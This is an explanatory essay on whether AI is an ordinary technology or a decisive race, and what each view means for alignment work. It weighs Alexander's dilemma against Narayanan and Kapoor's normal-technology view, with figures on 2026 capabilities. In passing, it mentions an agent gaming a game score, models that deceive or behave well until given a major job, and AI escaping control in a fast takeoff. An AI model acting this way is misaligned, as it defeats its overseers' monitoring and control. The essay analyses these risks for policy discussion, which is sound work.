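# Is AI an ordinary technology or a decisive race, and what does each answer mean for alignment?

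## What it means to call AI ordinary or race-critical

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often disagree about whether AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity, cars and the internet, or a race-critical one, like the atomic bomb, which a country needs to have before its rivals do. The answer affects how much effort goes into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Two common arguments for delaying alignment are that it can wait because AI is just another technology, and that it must wait because there is a race to win. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that many people want to use both arguments, although they rest on opposite assumptions.

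The best-known case for calling AI ordinary is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. An ordinary technology, which they call "normal", may transform society, but its effects spread gradually and under human control. A technology is race-critical if developing it first, even by months, would settle who holds power for a long time. The view that AI is race-critical has official backers in the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a commission reporting to Congress called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, and that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most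 urgent disputes over AI policy are really disagreements about whether AI is normal.

### Basic terms

Alignment is easiest to understand through examples of its failure. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, mention an AI agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Its designers wanted it to race, but its score rewarded hitting targets. Anyone watching the boat can spot the fault in seconds, but misalignment is harder to detect in a system whose work its developers can no longer check. Misuse is a different problem, in which the user has bad intentions and the system may do exactly what the user wants, as when a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a phishing email.

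Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outdo the best physicists, programmers and military planners at their own work. A chess program that beats every human player isn't superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Rendall and colleagues distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. They prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and point out that humans have always gained power by using tools.

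Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. There is already a partial example, in which AI speeds up the research but humans still take part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

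How far such a process goes depends on whether each round is shorter than the one before. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to build, and each generation halves the time the next one needs. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of generations would fit within two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. But if new ideas get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, every generation takes a year and progress is steady.

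In a fast takeoff, the extreme version of the shrinking series, AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days to months. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of going to sleep with China six months ahead of the United States and waking up to find that China has fusion, nanotechnology and starships. He was skeptical that this would happen with current methods, because computing power is often the limiting resource. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might instead develop slowly enough after AGI for states and societies to adapt.

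Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, armies and public bodies, as distinct from its invention. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same theme as the essay, illustrates the stages with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model is the invention. A code editor that uses the model is a product, and early adoption begins when individuals make simple apps with it. People adapt what they do to the new tool only later. A laboratory can therefore make a sudden advance while most offices keep working as they did the year before.

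A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next in time, computing power or capability. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might provide one by locating and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through, so that the enemy could no longer retaliate. They also note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even those of a superintelligence. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, since a country that can wreck its rival only by getting wrecked in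 return does not have a decisive advantage.

### Size, speed and the value of being first

Calling a technology "ordinary" conflates three questions: how large its effects are, how fast they come, and whether being first matters. A technology can be ordinary in one of these respects but not in another.

Electricity had very large effects, but they came slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains from electric power barely showed in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric machinery until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Electricity also didn't give its first user a lasting advantage. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that Edison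 got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. He gives much the same account of cars and computers.

Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample. Alexander calls them a binary technology, since a country either has them or does not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had somewhat less stealthy planes, but when it built the atomic bomb, no other country had a slightly worse one that could destroy half a city. Being first mattered a great deal in 1945, but even in this clearest historical case of a race-critical technology, the American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

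The same science can also produce a race in one use and none in another. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but that there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. They think nuclear power is the better analogy for accidents with civilian AI, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. We therefore can't tell from what they write about offices and hospitals whether being first would matter in a war.

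Being first could matter even if AI's effects start slowly. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It concludes that the United States, and the West more broadly, must keep control of the technology's direction. Conversely, if every leading country could reproduce each advance within a few months, and nothing decisive happened in those months, AI could remake the world economy in five years without giving anyone a lasting advantage.

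Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to intervene in between. "Ordinary" also does not mean small or predictable, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they correct readers who took it that way. They note that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots on some users surprised most observers.

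### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps on their own, now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities of public models that bear on AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. AI has also proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in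 *On mass-produced math*, put the share with full solutions at 63%, and the share with a complete computer-checkable proof at 42%. On November 20 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, fell to an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, as djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recounts. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the American frontier. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on December 3 by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

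These results measure capability and give less evidence of how soon the effects will reach everyone else. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was impressed by the October mathematics, but wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. Invention is therefore running well ahead of diffusion, as Narayanan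 and Kapoor would expect. Someone who thinks a takeoff is near would expect this too, because in a takeoff the decisive events happen inside a few laboratories before the rest of the economy has adjusted.

The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Raschka looked for the date when a public proprietary model first matched the Chinese model's score on a general index. Laboratories may have had private models at that level earlier, which would make the true gap longer. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. The gap can look much wider for particular abilities. In July the American and British government testing bodies published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment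 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on an earlier model in the same Chinese series. That model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A three-month lead would have mattered little in the history of electricity, but it could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff.

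### What each classification implies

Whether AI is ordinary or race-critical affects how urgent alignment is and what a country or company loses by developing or deploying AI later, including its position relative to rivals.

| If AI is… | How urgent is alignment? | How costly is delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Moderately: developers can find and repair faults as the technology spreads (disputed) | Mainly the benefits that arrive later, since rivals who get ahead do not stay ahead for long (disputed) |
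| Race-critical | Very: a serious failure may leave no chance to repair it (little disputed) | Very, if a rival would win and stay in control; perhaps not at all, if the likely result of racing is AI that nobody controls (most disputed) |

If AI is an ordinary technology, the dispute about alignment is whether the failures developers already see are engineering faults or early signs of a problem that will grow as AI becomes more capable. The dispute about delay is whether AI could gradually shift power toward the countries that use it best, even if it never gives anyone a decisive advantage.

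If AI is race-critical, few people deny that alignment matters, but they disagree about whether there is time for it. The answer depends on how much a state would lose by delaying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one of them ahead, that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the risk of catastrophe, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is. When the two are nearly level, the only stable outcome can be a race, even if both expect it to end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe. Under other conditions they face a trust dilemma, in which both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but neither wants to pause while the other races. A state may then lose a great deal by pausing alone, but both may be better off if they pause together,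 so the loss from delay depends on what the rival does as well as on what AI turns out to be.

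## The argument that the race cannot excuse neglect of alignment

Scott Alexander published *Most Technologies Aren't Races* on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and GPT-5 was still hypothetical. He was answering people who opposed any delay to AI because China might win the race. Whether AI is ordinary or race-critical, he argued, the race gives them no good reason to neglect alignment. His reasoning has seven steps:

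1. Either AI is an ordinary technology, or being first to develop it is decisive.
2. If AI is ordinary, a country that falls somewhat behind loses little, because it can steal the technology and catch up.
3. So if AI is ordinary, time spent on alignment is cheap.
4. If being first is decisive, this is because AI crosses a threshold and then improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up, as in a fast takeoff.
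5. In a fast takeoff, developers have no time to correct one version before the next arrives, so this is where misalignment is most likely and most harmful.
6. So if being first is decisive, a developer that neglects alignment in order to win will probably lose control of what it has built.
7. In neither case does the race excuse neglecting alignment.

The argument is valid because if one of two things must be true and the same conclusion follows from each, the conclusion holds whichever is true. This makes the argument useful when experts disagree about what kind of technology AI is. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman later made a related argument about the decisive case alone, that the assumptions behind the race also imply its dangers.

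Alexander does allow one good reason to race. If some companies cared about alignment and knew how to achieve it, he would want them to reach the dangerous threshold before companies that didn't care, although he would prefer everyone to cooperate in using the solution. In 2023 he thought this reason didn't apply in practice, because nobody knew how to align an AI at that threshold.

### Cars, stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb

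Alexander's historical cases of electricity, cars and computers are mainly evidence that falling behind in an ordinary technology does little harm. Karl Benz and Henry Ford both got rich, and Mannheim and Detroit still make cars, but Toyota and Tesla became just as important. Charles Babbage, Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Steve Jobs and Bill Gates all contributed to computing, and the center of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan. He thinks computers may have changed the balance of power only once, when the Bombes, British codebreaking machines, broke the German Enigma cipher. He adds that no part of American car policy is based on the fear that Chinese research into consumer cars will leave the American military behind.

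Several readers replied that countries did race over these technologies at the time, and in *Open Thread 271* Alexander called some of their pushback good. One of them, Erusian, argued that the United States dominated car making from about 1900 until the 1960s or 1970s, a period that included both world wars. In the second, the German army still relied heavily on horses while the Americans had trucks, so even a temporary lead can matter if a war happens while it lasts.

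It is harder to show that the Americans had this advantage because they were first. Benz built his car in Germany in 1886, years before any American car, but this early start did not motorize the German army. Germany had less oil than the United States and a smaller industrial base, so it might have run short of trucks regardless of who invented them. The example suggests that producing and using a technology on a large scale matters more than inventing it. Ding and Dafoe (2023), whose work Alexander also credited in the thread, are among those who explain national power this way. Alexander conceded that any technology with military applications is "more than zero a race", but still thought that under most assumptions AI was a race only in the sense that stealth aircraft are.

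On Astral Codex Ten, he compares AI to stealth aircraft, which vary in capability, rather than to the atomic bomb, because a country two years behind still has AI, though slightly worse. The one exception he sees is a fast takeoff, where whoever crosses the threshold has transformative AI and everyone else has nothing comparable.

But the gap in stealth was large. The American F-117 was in service in the 1980s and flew in the Gulf War of 1991, while China's J-20 did not reach its first operational unit until 2018. A technology can come in degrees and still leave rivals behind for decades. The example does support doubts about how much a lead is worth, because the United States had stealth aircraft almost to itself for about thirty years and still could not dictate to Russia or China, which kept their nuclear weapons.

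The atomic bomb was less of an either-or technology than it seems. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the United States needed years to build a large arsenal and the missiles to deliver it. Alexander writes that the brief American monopoly was enough to win the Second World War, but this overstates its effect, since Germany had already surrendered and Japan was close to defeat.

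In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if the Soviet Union, Japan or Nazi Germany had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. If he is right, the value of being first depends partly on how hostile the rivals already are. The same lead in AI could be worth little in peacetime but a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Alexander partly agrees, allowing that even an ordinary AI might change the outcome of a badly timed war.

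### Between ordinary and decisive

AI might also be neither an ordinary technology nor a decisive race. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the world without a sudden jump. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. He expected even that version to speed up the economy and strengthen armies nearly as much as full AGI would.

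Even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth far faster than the world economy has ever had. The research group AI Impacts counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. AI Impacts checked estimates of past world output for accelerations more abrupt than a slow takeoff and found only two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC.

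Alexander accepted that a slow takeoff would give countries some incentive to race, and tried to estimate how much. He took China to be about two years behind the United States in 2023. If output doubles every four years, a country with a two-year lead has 2^(2/4), or about 1.41, times its rival's GDP, an advantage of about 40%. With a three-month lead, which is what American models now have by some counts, the advantage would be only about 4%. But once output doubles every year, a three-month lead means about 19% more GDP, and a two-year lead means four times as much. These figures assume that a country's economy lags exactly as far behind as its AI models do. It might lag more or less, depending on how quickly firms adopt the models.

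Christiano's reasoning supports Alexander's claim that AI comes in degrees, since the runner-up would have something nearly as good as the leader's. It also creates a difficulty for the dilemma, which was supposed to make it unnecessary to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from neglecting alignment. In a slow takeoff, a delay does more harm than it would with an ordinary technology, while developers have more time to correct their systems than they would in a fast takeoff. Alignment may still be worth the delay, but showing this requires weighing the two harms.

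### What the argument leaves open

If AI is an ordinary technology, Alexander's argument removes an objection to alignment work but gives no reason to do it, because the value of the work also depends on how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity can agree that we would lose little from a delay and still see no need for more than the usual testing and repair. Alexander estimated the size of that loss in 2025.

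The positive reason to work on alignment has to come from evidence that AI could do serious harm even if it never gives any country a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research organization Convergence Analysis, points out that an AI might be able to take over or destabilize civilization without being able to reliably change the world order in favor of one side.

Mateusz also separates four claims that people who favor racing tend to run together:

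- It is possible to build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it is still the country's best option once its rivals react.

A person can reject any of these and still think that AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous and there is no decisive advantage to win, the case for alignment is strongest, because a developer that hurries takes the risk and gains little. Alexander's dilemma leaves out this possibility because it treats AI as dangerous mainly where being first is decisive.

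The charge of inconsistency is also weaker than it looks. Alexander says a lot of people want to have it both ways, but he names none of them, and the two claims may come from different people. An investor who compares AI to the internet and a defense official who compares it to nuclear weapons can oppose the same safety law without either being inconsistent. But the government they advise can't treat their reasons as supporting each other. If the investor is right about AI, the official is wrong, so each reason has to justify opposing the law on its own.

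Some readers replied that Alexander had misunderstood the case for racing. As they saw it, the case is that China will press ahead whatever the United States does, so slowing down would help China and make nobody safer. They said nobody claims that the race makes alignment unimportant. The point about China is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a weaker one to alignment work, because a developer that takes care reduces the risk from its own systems even if its rivals take none. If that developer is in the lead, its systems are also likely to be the first dangerous ones.

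The weakest evidence in the post is Alexander's remark that everyone he knows who expects a fast takeoff is a "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. People who worry about AI are more likely than others to think about takeoffs and to know Alexander. At least one reader replied that a fast takeoff was quite likely but need not lead to doom.

Alexander's better argument is that an AI which rewrites itself many times in one night gives its developers no chance to debug one level before it reaches the next. This assumes that good behavior at one level does not carry over to the next by itself. But it might, because an aligned AI would have a reason to keep its successors aligned, much as a kind person would refuse a drug that would make them cruel. A fast takeoff could then end well, but only if the developers had solved alignment before it started. This objection makes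 Alexander's premise less certain, but it also makes early alignment work more valuable.

There are other ways out of the dilemma. An ordinary technology can shift power between states, because some adopt it faster and more widely than others. A lead that grows gradually can compound if the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next. Alignment may be easy, or the leader may be able to achieve it before its rivals catch up. Someone unsure what kind of technology AI is may reasonably give some weight to both claims, as long as the weights don't add up to more than one.

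### Who controls AI after a singularity

Alexander also claims on Astral Codex Ten that it would matter little who won the race, assuming the AI stays aligned. He imagines a technological singularity, in which AI produces several thousand years' worth of advances in a few years. Afterward, he argues, there would be so much wealth that disputes over how to divide it would no longer feel urgent. He also argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and would have no reason to do so again if he controlled a singularity, because nobody could revolt against him. The winner would need only enough decency not to ruin things for everyone else, and Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all have that much. He would accept decisions made by China's National People's Congress, under the US constitution or under Meta's corporate charter, and he doesn't think the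 choice between them is worth risking human survival.

Great wealth would remove one motive for oppression, the struggle over scarce goods, but rulers have also persecuted people for their religion, sexuality and opinions, often harming their own countries. Such a ruler doesn't have to be a sadist, and may sincerely believe that persecution benefits the victims. If revolt is impossible, a ruler has less to fear from the people, but they also lose their last means of restraining the ruler. Alexander was also judging three particular men who were powerful in 2023. Biden left office less than two years later, and control over a singularity could pass to anyone who inherited or seized it.

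We can use invented numbers to work out how much the main argument depends on this claim. Suppose a country that rushes is certain to be first, while one that takes care has a 20% chance of losing to a rival that rushes. A future under the country's own aligned AI counts as 1, a future in which nobody controls the AI counts as 0, and a future under the rival's aligned AI falls somewhere in between. The rival runs the same risk of losing control as anyone else who rushes.

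| Risk of losing control if the country rushes | Risk if it takes care | Value of the rival's control | Expected value of rushing | Expected value of taking care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When the risk is high, taking care is better even if a future under the rival is worth only half as much. So if Alexander is right that a fast takeoff is extremely dangerous, he doesn't need to claim that it matters little who has control. When the risk is low, the answer depends on how bad the rival's control would be. People who think alignment is fairly easy therefore can't ignore that question, because it may decide whether they should rush.

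The table also assumes that victory by one's own side is the best outcome, which is uncertain too. Mateusz lists concentration of power among the dangers of the race, including on the American side. A decisive AI might leave power with a small group, such as the US government and the companies that built the AI. This could corrupt the group's values and erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect. A voter who fears concentrated power therefore has reason to care who controls a decisive AI, but also to doubt that anyone should have one.

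## The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Alexander's dilemma implies that alignment work has little downside if AI is an ordinary technology, but it leaves open whether anyone needs that work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest answer. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of advanced AI without first solving alignment. They expect AI methods to keep improving, and their claim is about how long better models will take to change the world. In their 2025 guide, they warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it.

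### From methods to adaptation

Their framework has four stages: better methods, products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organizations and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

Self-driving cars illustrate the limits on products. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data and the data improve the cars. But progress took over two decades because they had to collect the data on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

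Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The health software company Epic offered hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

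Adaptation takes longest. The main example is electric power, which factories took 40 years to benefit from. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears, and owners at first simply replaced that engine with electric power. The gains came only when they took advantage of being able to send electricity wherever a machine needed it. Narayanan thinks companies that hope to replace a worker with an AI agent are repeating the owners' first mistake.

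The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay, because a manager can ask an AI system how to reorganize a firm, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. But even with a good plan for their factories, countries would still have had to pass new labor laws. AI can draft a law in seconds, but legislatures still have to pass it.

### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

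In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power. A model might be able to trade shares better than any human, but it has no power over the market until someone gives it an account and money. People who fear superintelligence expect very capable systems to gain power whatever we do, so they want to make sure those systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they propose to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

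Many of the methods come from ordinary engineering. A company can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every action, because they expect that the human would approve everything without looking or that the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They predict that a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as many factory workers now supervise machines.

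### Why they expect regulation to tame most races

A race can make companies careless, as it has in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such races to companies not bearing the full cost of their accidents. Once regulators shifted those costs to the companies, through inspections, standards or liability, carelessness stopped being an advantage. Because each industry has its own hazards, Narayanan and Kapoor want separate rules for AI in each one.

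Their main example from AI is again self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. It fell behind after losing its license and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla had also been aggressive, but when the essay appeared it was still unclear how much this would hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause commercial success. Four companies are too few to establish this, but Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its license, which is evidence that regulation played a role.

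They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to build feeds that held people's attention, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them. When a car hits someone, it is easy to see whose car it was. It is much harder to show that a feed made a teenager depressed, and researchers still disagree about it. Regulation is therefore likely to work where people can see the harm and trace it to a product, and some uses of AI will resemble social media more than cars.

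Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, because a country that lets companies deploy unsafe AI mostly harms its own people. For this reason, they compare AI with nuclear power, where a backlash held the industry back in many countries. The comparison has limits, since the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread fallout across Europe. It also leaves out deliberate attacks. The essay treats cyberattacks on other countries as misuse, and it excludes military AI because that involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. Their argument is therefore a reply to people who want weaker safety rules for commercial AI in order to beat China, but not to military concerns about Chinese weapons.

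### Why they give alignment a small role

Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose aligning models, which has made chatbots less offensive and easier to sell, but they doubt that it can be the main protection against misuse. A model often has no information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from an advertiser or a criminal who wants the reader's password. They think the better defenses lie downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and training for employees. They expect such defenses to help against a misaligned AI too, because a system that resists human hackers should also be harder for an AI to break into.

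"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements showed which. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where more observation would not tell us much about what people will decide to do.

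Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the risk is real because of how organizations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to get more material. They reply that nobody would give such a system so much power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

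This reply doesn't work if an AI behaves well in minor jobs because it is waiting for a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on downstream defenses if detection fails.

Later in 2025 they put less weight on detection. They wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the researchers behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and needs more research, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. So even the best-known defenders of the ordinary view don't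 think alignment can be ignored. But they expect other forms of control to hold if alignment fails, whereas the AI 2027 researchers expect those to fail too as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### Narayanan's keynote and the reliability study

Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 9 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, that no capability milestone will unlock the economic rewards of AI. He was responding to people who want a race to AGI like the Manhattan Project because they think the first country to reach a certain capability will collect those rewards. He thinks existing models could already transform the economy but are held back by obstacles that the next model won't remove: unreliability, regulation, the difficulty of connecting models to other systems, and professional knowledge that nobody has written down.

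He also denied that recursive self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence. A company that announced self-improvement might only mean that a model had tried many small changes to its own design and kept those that worked, which software has been able to do for years. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI worldwide. Even then, limits outside the laboratory would remain. New medical treatments need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

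Reliability is the obstacle he has measured most directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks has 165 problems for a general assistant, which require browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

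The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They calculated 12 measures from the results and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

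The measure of consistency shows why accuracy is not enough. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents are both 70% accurate. The first solves the same 70% of tasks every time and always fails the rest, so it scores 1, and a company can safely give it the tasks it solves. The second has a 70% chance of solving each task, so over many attempts it scores 0.16, and someone has to check everything it does.

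Narayanan told the conference that accuracy had risen sharply over about 24 months, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks but hardly at all on general assistant tasks. Newer models were better at predicting their overall accuracy, and they broke fewer rules. They were still inconsistent, and many still failed when the researchers reworded a request. On the general tasks, they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

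The study is good evidence that better models aren't automatically dependable, but the small rise may understate the progress. A model that used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it half the time has become more useful, yet its consistency score on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. Hard tasks moving into this middle range may explain some of the flat trend. A ten-point rise also means more from a higher starting point, since going from 50 to 60 removes a fifth of the shortfall, while going from 85 to 95 removes two thirds. Rabanser and colleagues note that the two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of real work, and that they ran each with only one kind of supporting software, although another might have given different results.

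Unreliability also matters less when a person checks the work. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite the assistants' mistakes, because they can review the code before using it. Narayanan therefore expects AI that works alongside people to do better for now than AI that replaces them.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great discoveries that connect seemingly unrelated fields. He allowed a few narrow exceptions, such as the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Less than five months later, AI had produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and many other famous conjectures. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also mentions the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the original to a wider family of functions.

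Narayanan can explain part of this, because he had said that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be verified, and a computer can verify a proof. But he had also called creativity the best example of a task that nobody can verify, and treated it as a barrier to humanlike AI. The proofs suggest that when the result can be checked, AI either has the creativity it needs or can manage without it. At least in mathematics, he seems to have underestimated how soon AI would get past that barrier.

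Some mathematicians think proofs were never the main point of their work. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that its real product is human understanding, and calls proofs the residue. Braverman thinks people can still decide which mathematics is worth doing. These are good reasons to keep employing mathematicians, but they are little evidence of what AI can or can't do. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who ask to be woken when AI achieves some dramatic feat, then name another feat once it does. He recalls that 20 years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems.

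The proofs haven't yet transformed the economy, so they don't refute the claim that diffusion is slow. They matter more for recursive self-improvement, because much AI research also has results that a computer can check, such as whether a change makes a model faster or cheaper to train. If AI can make major discoveries in mathematics because it can check its answers, it may be able to do the same in these parts of AI research.

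By September, Narayanan was no longer relying on AI's lack of creativity. In a note about a chart Anthropic had published of how much of its work AI was doing, he said his team had found in experiments that AI agents lacked creativity and judgment, but he set this aside because it might soon change. He argued instead that even if AI automated every task people can specify, hard-to-define work would remain between the tasks, so humans would still be a bottleneck. He welcomed this as a way to stay in control, and suggested that governments regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement, which would remove the bottleneck. This is a significant concession, because the original essay had said that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact, and Narayanan now thinks a process inside the laboratory could weaken human control.

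### Forecasting and persuasion

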